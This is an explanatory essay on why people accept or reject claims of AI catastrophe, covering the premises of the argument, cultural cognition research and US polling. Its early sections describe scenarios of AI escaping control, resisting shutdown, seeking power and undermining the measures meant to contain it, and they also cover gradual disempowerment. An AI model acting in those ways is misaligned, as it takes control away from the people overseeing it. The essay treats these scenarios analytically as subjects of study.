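# Why Communities Accept or Reject Claims of AI Catastrophe

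## The claim of AI catastrophe and the premises people dispute

AI catastrophe is mass death, or a lasting loss of human control over the future, caused by artificial intelligence (AI) systems or the people using them. The gravest version is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some communities, including many people who build AI, treat the danger as urgent. Others dismiss it, for reasons that have little in common. For example, a philosopher may dismiss it because she thinks no machine can have goals, while a campaigner may accept every technical claim the philosopher rejects but think biased software matters more today.

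### Three forms of the claim

In the most familiar claim of AI catastrophe, AI escapes human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. It adds that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include both AI actively undermining the measures meant to contain it and people passively handing over control.

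People might also misuse AI that stays under their control and works exactly as they want, for instance to mount cyberattacks or design new biological weapons.

The newest form of the claim describes a slower catastrophe. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures serve human wants partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Wages make up around 60% of US output and consumer spending around 70%, so firms depend on humans as workers and customers, and governments depend on them as taxpayers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears. A state living on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, and a firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that did not. People could end up unable to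 command resources or influence events even if output boomed and no AI system plotted against them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technical progress continues without interruption while human influence fades, an assumption that needs its own defence.

### How the claim reached the public

Philosophers had worked out much of the argument before most people heard of it. The best-known public landmark came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google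 DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement is deliberately short, which has the drawback that people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and at 50% can both sign it, even if they disagree about how it would happen.

A second wave of warnings came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar warnings from others at the leading companies. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported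 that the Pentagon rejected the extinction warning.

### The five premises

The argument for taking AI catastrophe seriously needs roughly five things to be true.

1. Capability: people will build AI that outperforms humans at most tasks.
2. Agency: that AI will act effectively toward goals.
3. Loss of control: its goals may diverge from ours, and nobody will correct them in time.
4. Means of harm: it could then do mass harm despite human defences.
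5. Priority: the risk deserves attention now, ahead of other uses of effort.

The capability premise involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The third premise rests on misalignment, where a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.

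The first four premises are factual and the fifth is a value judgement. The list condenses a more careful argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asks whether, by 2070, it will be feasible to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works, and whether there will be strong incentives to build it. He then asks whether safe versions will be much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. If so, he asks whether some of the unsafe ones will seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage, whether that will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power, and whether that would be an existential catastrophe. The last question is partly one of value, so here it belongs with priority.

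The chain of premises fits the escape story best. In a case of misuse, a human supplies the goal, so the argument does not need the loss-of-control premise. In the gradual story, no single system has to pursue anything harmful, because competition between firms and between states causes the damage.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scores existing experiments on whether they measure what they are meant to measure and whether the results carry over to real conditions. It rates the evidence for loss of control as "weak plausibility". Current and near-term models may have some of the relevant properties, but the studies are not yet strong or consistent enough to establish that they do. The review attributes this weakness to immature testing methods and warns against reading the weak evidence as a finding of low risk.

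### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping one's goals unaltered, help with almost any final goal. An AI with a harmless-looking task might therefore come into conflict with people by resisting shutdown or seeking power, even though nobody wanted it to.

The standard statement of instrumental convergence comes from Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, which credits earlier work by Stephen Omohundro. Bostrom pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and found that 63% had either never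 heard of instrumental convergence or only heard the name.

Some people who know the argument for AI catastrophe well are unconvinced. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that are often made together. The first is that power would help with many goals, and the second is that agents with those goals will pursue it. The second doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many things, for example, but Thorstad's other values rule out robbing a bank. The argument for catastrophe requires a third, stronger claim, that AI would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The usual evidence comes from small systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to open chests with keys but then hoarded keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that such errors will become catastrophic in language models, which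 can explain why hoarding keys misses the point.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses formal models of agents that choose between uncertain outcomes. The paper finds some truth in the idea that artificial agents would pursue power by default, but limited use for it in prediction, because in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing the agent's goals. The idea is more predictive for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, which are the agents people worry about.

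Thorstad seems right that "power is useful" does not, without further argument, imply catastrophe. But the objection based on language models is weaker than it looks. A model that gives the decent answer when asked has shown that it knows the answer, but it might not act on it. The orthogonality thesis is about this gap between knowing and acting.

### How small differences multiply

Suppose two readers consider the four factual premises. Both are invented, and so are their numbers. Each reader gives every premise a probability on the supposition that the earlier ones are true. The first reader says 0.8 each time:

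0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

The second says 0.4 each time:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.026

At any single step the disagreement is ordinary. One reader thinks the premise is probably true, and the other thinks it is a bit less likely than not. But if their estimates differ by a factor of two at each of four steps, their conclusions differ by a factor of sixteen. The first reader thinks catastrophe is nearly as likely as not, while the second puts it at about one in forty. Each may find the other's conclusion absurd without finding any single step absurd.

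Carlsmith assigned probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% to six premises and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of AI catastrophe by 2070. Using low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022 Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10%.

Some of the people who fear AI most distrust estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky gives the example of Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, the same method gave him a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets had him at 74%. Yudkowsky argues that people fail to imagine how much they would revise their views if the early stages happened. He adds that they avoid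 assigning high probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely, and that they forget there may be other ways to reach the outcome. One commenter replied that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, multiplied stages all the time and got good results.

Both can be right, because multiplying the probabilities is valid and the problem is in the probabilities themselves. Carlsmith knew of these biases and tried restating the argument with three premises. This again gave about 5%, though Carlsmith admits that it is a weak test for someone already used to the longer version.

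The neglect of other routes matters most here, because the product covers only one. The entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* on the Effective Altruism Forum describes the general pattern: a disaster may happen if two conditions both hold, or if a third holds alone. Misuse and gradual loss of influence are separate routes of this kind, and Carlsmith's figure leaves misuse out. If each invented reader added one more route, independent of the first and just as likely, the totals would rise to about 0.65 and 0.05. These totals are only illustrations, because most real routes need very capable AI and so are not independent. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of the opposite mistake, in which someone who lists many routes and guesses slightly high on each can make almost anything look probable.

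### Which premise each kind of sceptic denies

Sceptics dispute different premises of the argument. Thorstad notes that some critics doubt anyone can build powerful enough systems, others doubt that the worst kinds of disempowerment will follow, and a few doubt that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe at all. The table matches five broad kinds of doubt to the premises they concern. It simplifies these positions, and the religious row fits least well because faith also gives some believers reason for alarm.

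| Form of scepticism | Main premise in dispute | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | Means of harm; sometimes agency | God, not a machine, decides humanity's end; a mind needs a soul |
| Metaphysical | Agency | Machines have no minds or goals of their own |
| Ethics-first | Priority | Harms that AI already does have the first claim on effort |
| Technical | Capability; loss of control | Current methods will stall, or engineers will fix faults as they appear |
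| Economic | Capability (its speed and scale); priority | Bottlenecks slow everything down, and the benefits justify the risk |

A sceptic needs to deny only one of these premises. Someone who denies any of the first four rejects the escape story, while someone who denies only the fifth disputes what to do about the facts rather than the facts themselves. Rebuttals often fail because they defend a premise the sceptic doesn't dispute, as when someone who thinks the money should go elsewhere is shown better benchmark scores.

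### Three kinds of disagreement

Empirical disagreements are about facts, causes, or predictions, and observation could in principle settle them. One example is whether AI systems will resist shutdown outside the laboratory. Disagreements about the first four premises are mostly empirical, although settling some of them could mean observing events that nobody wants to happen.

A definitional disagreement is about what a word should cover. Field's survey defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, a higher bar than matching skilled people at most intellectual work. Two people with identical forecasts could give different dates for AGI because they define it differently. Carlsmith handles this problem well for the word "intelligence" by letting readers who object to it substitute a list of abilities, such as planning, learning and communicating.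 If people still disagree after the substitution, their disagreement is about something other than the word.

Evaluative disagreement is about what is good or what deserves priority, and it can persist even when people agree on every fact. Two people may both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still disagree about how much priority it deserves, because one gives great weight to future generations and the other to people who are suffering now. The priority premise is also partly factual, because it depends on whether effort spent today would reduce the risk.

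Surveys can ask separately how likely people think an AI catastrophe is and whether they think the risk should be a priority. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked both questions at a Harvard book talk, using the 2023 statement for the one about priority. Before the talk, 57% of the 89 respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 40% or more, assuming companies went largely unimpeded, but 93% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. So at least 36% wanted it treated as a priority while giving it less than a 40% chance, which shows that the two judgments can differ. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and Soares was the speaker, so the percentages are a poor guide to other people's views.

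A person could accept any of the factual premises and doubt the next, but the answers tend to go together. The experts in Field's survey who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people can always switch it off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Field thinks this reflects two different views of AI, as a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, so the pattern is suggestive at best. A rival explanation is cultural cognition, the theory that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their groups' worldview.

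## How worldview shapes what people see as dangerous

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people who disagree about what is dangerous are also disagreeing about how to live together. Later researchers used "worldview" to mean a person's settled preference about how society should be ordered. Douglas and Wildavsky thought that each worldview leads people to notice certain dangers and overlook others.

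Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Grid" is how far rank, sex, age or office decides what a person may do, and "group" is how much people depend on one another. Together they give four ways of life, which Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Cultural Maze*, describe roughly as follows:

- Hierarchists (high grid, strong group) value order and think everyone has a proper role.
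- Egalitarians (low grid, strong group) want everyone to have an equal say.
- Individualists (low grid, weak group) prize free choice and accept the differences in power that result.
- Fatalists (high grid, weak group) think forces beyond human control run their lives.

Douglas connected worldviews to fear through blame. If people believe that breaking a group's rules puts everyone in danger, they have a reason to punish the rule-breaker. Ancient Jews, for example, believed that defying God's commandments would bring fever and blight. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan imagines a modern version on Manhattan's Upper West Side, where people might blame floods and fires on corporate industry and overconsumption. The theory predicts that individualists will resist that idea because it leads to limits on commerce, and that hierarchists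 will resist it because it sounds like an attack on the competence of the people in charge.

Douglas and Wildavsky held that people adopt certain beliefs because those beliefs support their way of life. The weak point in this original theory was that it did not explain how a belief's usefulness to a group leads individual members to hold it. Kahan's theory of cultural cognition tries to explain this with ordinary psychology.

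### Measuring a worldview

Early researchers gave each worldview its own questionnaire, and some people scored high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism. For those people the theory predicted nothing definite. Kahan and his collaborators at Yale's Cultural Cognition Project used two scales instead, each running between opposite poles. These are four of the statements:

| Scale | Agreement raises the score | Agreement lowers the score |
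|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy–egalitarianism | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" | "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal" |
| Individualism–communitarianism | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" | "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met" |

Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 4 or from 1 to 6. If someone gives the equal-rights statement a 5 out of 6 and the wealth statement a 2, researchers reverse the second answer to 5, so both answers count equally toward hierarchy. They then combine the answers on each scale, which places the person at a point on a two-dimensional map. A "hierarchical individualist" is anyone who scores above the sample's average on both scales, even if only slightly.

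Kahan's map of worldviews has no fatalists. In the high-grid, weak-group corner, where the original theory puts them, he has someone like the cowboy in the old Marlboro advertisements, who resents outside interference with his ranch but expects everyone on it to know their place. Kahan says he never understood how fatalism could be a group's way of life. That may be fair, but the two theories then differ on a quarter of the map, so evidence for Kahan's version does not automatically support the original.

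### From worldview to belief

Kahan's account starts with identity-protective cognition, the tendency to treat evidence in ways that protect one's standing in a valued group. Someone who comes to believe that the group's favourite activity is dangerous may lose friends and status, so people unconsciously lean toward the beliefs their group holds. Kahan's main evidence is a survey of 1,800 Americans. White men tend to rate many dangers lower than women and minorities do, but in the survey the racial gap over environmental risks disappeared once the researchers controlled for worldview, and the gender gap disappeared once they controlled for the extreme scepticism of hierarchical white men. Kahan reasons that these men get their status from the industries and offices criticised in environmental warnings. The survey results fit this explanation, but a survey cannot show what motivated the respondents.

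Worldview affects how people handle new information. They accept evidence that fits their views and find fault with the rest, a pattern called biased assimilation. As a result, two groups can read the same balanced article and end up further apart.

Most people can't check the evidence on a technical risk themselves, so they have to choose whom to trust. Kahan's team gave 1,500 Americans arguments for and against the safety of the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Some respondents saw the arguments attributed to invented professors, whose photographs and book titles suggested their values. Hierarchical individualists already thought the vaccine riskier than egalitarian communitarians did. The gap grew when each side heard its expected argument from a professor who seemed to share its values. When the professors swapped arguments, the gap shrank,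 and communitarians even rated the vaccine riskier than individualists did.

Memory may then reinforce the division. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and Kahan suggests that they more readily notice and recall examples that fit their views. In one experiment, respondents judged whether an author was a trustworthy expert on climate change, nuclear power or handguns. The author always had a doctorate from an elite university and belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences, but researchers randomly varied whether his book called the risk high or low. Respondents were far more likely to accept him as an expert when he agreed with their side. If people count only the experts who agree with them, they will eventually believe that most experts do. A separate survey found that both sides misjudged scientific opinion on issues where the academy's reports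 contradicted their views. The experiment measured whom people accept as an expert, though, so the claim about memory is an inference.

The policy attached to a warning can also change whether people believe it. Kahan's team showed respondents a news story about a scientific panel's findings on global warming. In one version the panel recommended stricter pollution controls, and in the other it recommended more nuclear power. The findings were the same, but individualists and hierarchists were more likely to believe them in the nuclear version. The argument for AI catastrophe is supposed to establish the facts first and the priority premise last, but this experiment suggests that people sometimes judge the facts by what they would have to do about them.

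### The nanotechnology experiment

People usually hear about a risk from sources they already like, so it is hard to tell whether worldview shapes how they interpret evidence or only which evidence they choose. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, because in 2006 over 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

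Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested whether the public would come to like nanotechnology as it learned more. Many researchers expected this because polls had found that the few people who knew about nanotechnology liked it. The experiment, published in a journal as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), included 1,862 American adults. About 1,500 read only a neutral definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on benefits, such as new treatments for disease and cheaper energy, and one on risks, such as harm to people who breathe in the particles. Everyone then rated whether benefits or risks would be greater on a four-point scale, with higher numbers favouring benefits.

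| Group | Definition only | Balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians who read both paragraphs differed significantly, in the direction the theory predicts, while those who read only the definition did not. The overall average hardly changed, so a poll that reported only the average would have suggested that the information had no effect.

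Kahan's later chapter presents the result more dramatically. The share who thought benefits outweighed risks rose from 61% to 86% among hierarchical individualists and fell from 61% to 23% among egalitarian communitarians. But those percentages come from a simulation based on a statistical model. In the raw averages, each group moved by 0.16 points, and the gap between them changed by 0.32, about a tenth of the scale's range. The 350 readers were split into four groups, so each average comes from fewer than about a hundred people. The division is evidence for the theory, but it is much smaller than in the simulation. Individualism also seems to have mattered more than hierarchy, since hierarchical communitarians moved toward worry along with the egalitarian ones.

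The study also cast doubt on the polls that had prompted it. Among respondents who read only the definition, 81% of those familiar with nanotechnology expected its benefits to outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease and private guns, and learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. Individualists, men and people with more education were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology. Kahan said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that "people who are enthused by technology" tend to learn about new technologies before others do.

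### What the theory predicts for AI

If AI follows the same course, people who know little about it should begin to divide by worldview only as they hear the arguments. Hierarchical individualists should then become less worried and egalitarian communitarians more worried. The enthusiasm of early users would be a poor guide to what everyone else will think later.

The direction of the split is less certain than the split itself. Hierarchical individualists sometimes see more danger than others do, as they did with the HPV vaccine. People's reactions seem to depend on whom a warning appears to accuse. "Reckless companies are endangering us all" should appeal to egalitarians, while "Machines will overthrow human authority" might appeal to hierarchists. Some of the warnings about AI have also come from the heads of AI companies, which makes the usual cues harder to read. The theory's flexibility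 is a weakness, because it can explain a split in either direction after the event and so has not predicted much.

A sharper test would copy the global warming experiment by giving people identical evidence about AI catastrophe but different remedies, such as strict regulation of companies in one version and a national defence programme in the other. If cultural cognition is at work, changing the remedy should make some groups more likely to believe the evidence and others less likely.

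Kahan and colleagues thought nanotechnology could become a focus of cultural conflict, as nuclear power did, but they didn't consider this inevitable. In the HPV experiment, people divided less when the professors on both sides were equally close to them in values. So whether AI becomes a focus of cultural conflict depends partly on who argues each side.

### Does skill with numbers make people more partisan?

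One might hope that people who reason well would resist all this. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan (2017) and three colleagues reported the opposite. They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, meaning skill and care with numbers, and then a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
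| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream did worse, since 223 of 298 users got better (about 75%), compared with 107 of 128 non-users (about 84%). At a glance the cream seems to work, because 223 is the biggest number. Other respondents saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns, with crime going up or down. The researchers also switched the column headings for some respondents, so that the right answer sometimes favoured gun control and sometimes counted against it.

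Overall, 59% of respondents got the answer wrong. On the skin cream question, numerate people did better and politics made no difference. On the gun question, people did better when the right answer suited their politics. This advantage was 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 points among people with high numeracy. Kahan's explanation is that numerate people stop at the quick answer when they like it and do the arithmetic when they don't. The 20-point difference had a margin of error of 16 points, so even in the original data it could have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

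Most later attempts to repeat the result have not supported it. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), 746 mostly British participants read the table as evidence about immigration policy. Their values biased their answers, but numerate participants were no more divided than the rest. Connor and colleagues also list four earlier successful replications, one by members of Kahan's own team. Kahan and a co-author had argued that failed replications used small samples that did not represent typical Americans.

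Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) took up that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 Americans from a nationally representative panel, after confirming with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough, and tested them on five political topics. Participants were 9 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy as much when the answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome. On gun control, the original topic, the less numerate half showed a clear bias and the more numerate half showed almost none. Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent team that had reproduced the original finding, six that had failed and three that had mixed results. Their count is open to dispute because it omits two of the successes that Connor and colleagues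 list.

Even the basic bias does not appear on every topic. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people who read similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

Politics probably has a modest biasing effect on how people read evidence on some topics, and skill with numbers probably does not generally make this worse. So the idea that clever people are better at fooling themselves is not a good reason to dismiss a technically able believer in AI catastrophe, or an equally able sceptic.

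### Objections to the theory

Worldview explains only a modest part of why people differ. For example, a correlation of 0.3 between worldview and worry would be respectable in survey research, but it would account for just 9% of the variation (0.3 squared). Kahan replies that worldview explained differences over risks from gun ownership to climate change better than education, income, personality or political ideology did. That shows only that it was a better predictor than some weak ones. A small effect can still matter politically when it is shared by millions of people, but it is a poor basis for guessing why one particular person doubts that AI is dangerous.

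The scales may also measure something too close to what they are supposed to explain. For example, agreeing that the government interferes too much already partly answers the question of whether industry needs regulating. This objection applies less to the experiments than to the surveys, because the researchers randomly assigned which information or expert each participant saw.

The scales also transfer poorly between countries. Borozdina and colleagues tested a different set of statements, based on the original four worldviews, on 558 people in Arkansas and 1,374 in Seoul. In Seoul, answers to the hierarchy statements were not consistent with one another, and the worldviews predicted environmental concern less well. Kahan accepts that his own statements would probably fail abroad, since there is little reason to expect a Swede or a Brazilian to react as an American does to a remark about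 "welfare cheats". He thinks researchers should write new statements for each country, and Lord (2018) did so for the United Kingdom in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*. In a national survey of 1,533 people, the British scales predicted views of risk broadly in line with the theory.

Kahan's reply is reasonable but makes the theory harder to refute. He allows both the statements and the disputed dangers to vary from country to country, so a failed test abroad can always be blamed on a bad questionnaire. American findings about worldview may therefore be a poor guide to opinion about AI in South Korea or Brazil.

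No one has firmly shown that worldviews cause fears. Lord tried to test this with 594 people by nudging some of them toward egalitarianism and then asking about risks, but the nudge did not change their worldviews, so the experiment was inconclusive. The anthropologist Stephen Rayner suggested that outlooks belong to institutions, and that people adopt and drop them as they move between work, home and university. Kahan doubted this, but said a fair test would be to move people at random between such places and see whether their fears change. He knew of no one who had tried it.

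The last objection is that much of this behaviour may be rational. Kahan agrees in the sense that believing what one's group believes can be the sensible choice, since a single person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate but can lose that person friends. However, this self-interest gives no reason to think the belief is true.

But people who are sincerely trying to find the truth can also hear the same claims, reason correctly and end up far apart because they trust different sources. Imagine that Ann and Ben both start out thinking it 50% likely that a new material is dangerous. The manufacturer says it is safe, and a campaign group says it is dangerous. Ann thinks campaigners would call it dangerous whatever the facts, so she ignores them. She thinks a manufacturer would call a safe product safe 90% of the time and a dangerous one safe only 30% of the time. By the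 standard rules of probability, her estimate of danger should fall to 25%. Ben thinks manufacturers always say their products are safe, so he ignores this one. He thinks campaigners call about 80% of dangerous products and 20% of safe ones dangerous, so by the same rules his estimate should rise to about 80%.

Connor and colleagues point out that even experts find it hard to say how to weigh nanotechnology's risks and benefits, so participants in the nanotechnology experiment could have reached different conclusions without anyone making a mistake. The numeracy experiments are stronger evidence of faulty reasoning, because the table has a right answer.

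Whether Ann and Ben are being reasonable depends on where their trust comes from. Ann has evidence about campaigners' reliability if she has watched them raise false alarms, but not if she distrusts them only because they vote differently. Shared values are a good reason to trust someone's advice about what matters, but a poor reason to trust their account of how a machine will behave. Someone who chooses an AI expert for shared values may therefore get good guidance on the priority premise, but has little reason to expect it on the other four.

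## Who fears AI catastrophe, and how far worldview explains it

Cultural cognition theory predicts that people will divide over a new technology as they hear more about it. Americans have heard a great deal about AI since 2023, and pollsters have repeatedly asked them whether it could wipe out humanity. Most now express some worry, liberals more than conservatives, but the sizes of the majority and the divide depend heavily on how pollsters word the question.

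### Concerned, likely or important

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), a national survey, found that 73% of US adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

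The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues.

| What respondents said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
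| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune |
| At least a significant risk | 37% | The Express Tribune |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | Jain |
| AI is one of my two top issues | 6% | Jain |

"Concerned" is the easiest of these words to agree with, because it fits both someone who expects a catastrophe and someone who puts the chance at 1% and thinks that is far too high. "Could potentially" makes agreement easier still. So the 73% figure shows how many people are worried, but it is a poor guide to how likely they think a catastrophe is.

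The word "likely" refers to probability, but people use it loosely, and some who call an event likely may mean only that they can imagine it. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% said the same of an alien invasion. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three causes they considered most likely. 55% chose nuclear war, which 70% had called likely in 2023.

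Expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters in The Argument's poll treated AI as a leading issue. In the poll, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not choose AI as one of their top two issues, while about 2% thought it likely and did. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction chose AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These shares are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

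Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. That is plausible, though some of these voters may not have meant "likely" very seriously, and others may think no politician can do anything about it. By contrast, many people in the audience at the Harvard book talk wanted AI risk treated as a priority but didn't think catastrophe was likely. However, they only had to agree that it should be a priority, and didn't have to drop another issue to make room for it.

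The Argument ran its poll before the wave of warnings in September, so its figures might be higher now. But broader opinion had barely changed since March, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll, which found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

People worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Someone who fears misuse need not believe that AI could escape human control, but a poll that asks only about a "threat to humanity" groups these people with those who expect it to.

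Answers about what to do depend just as much on wording. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% held that view. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI is "good enough" and favoured a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% preferred to slow down. Much of the support for a pause probably comes from people who would choose a slowdown if the pollster offered one.

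### The gap between liberals and conservatives

YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the figures for September 2026 at 61% and 44%. Almost all of the change came from liberals, who were three points less likely than conservatives to be concerned in 2023 and 17 points more likely in 2026.

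Another YouGov survey, reported by the radio station WIOD in *Poll* (2023), supports the 2023 result. In it, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race.

General unease about AI used to be more common on the right. Republicans were once more likely than Democrats to tell the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) cites several earlier surveys, including Pew's, in which conservatives tended to be more concerned than liberals. So Americans did not bring a ready-made partisan reaction to AI, as they might have to a new coal mine.

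The size of the partisan gap today depends on the question. In a July survey, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that nearly equal shares of both parties saw at least some risk to society from AI, and concluded that AI was still a relatively nonpartisan issue. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, found a small difference over AI's effects and a large one over regulation. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found the largest gap, on whether the risks are "very serious".

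| Question | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses at least some risk to society (July 2026) | 85% | 84% | 1 | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative (June–July 2026) | 41% | 36% | 5 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (September 2026; Harris and Trump voters) | 70% | 60% | 10 | The Express Tribune |
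| Concerned about AI ending humanity (September 2026; liberals and conservatives) | 61% | 44% | 17 | YouGov |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (June–July 2026) | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI's risks are very serious (September 2026) | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |

Part of this pattern comes from how the questions were worded and which groups were compared. If a question is so mild that 85% of people agree with it, the parties have little room to differ. Comparing liberals with conservatives leaves out moderates, which usually makes a gap look wider than a comparison of the parties would. Even so, the table shows that Americans disagree much more about what government should do than about whether AI will be bad for the country.

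Independents do not fall between Democrats and Republicans in their views of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 46% of independents viewed AI's effects negatively, a larger share than among supporters of either party. Fox News (2026) found a similar pattern among 1,001 registered voters in April, when 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats viewed AI unfavourably.

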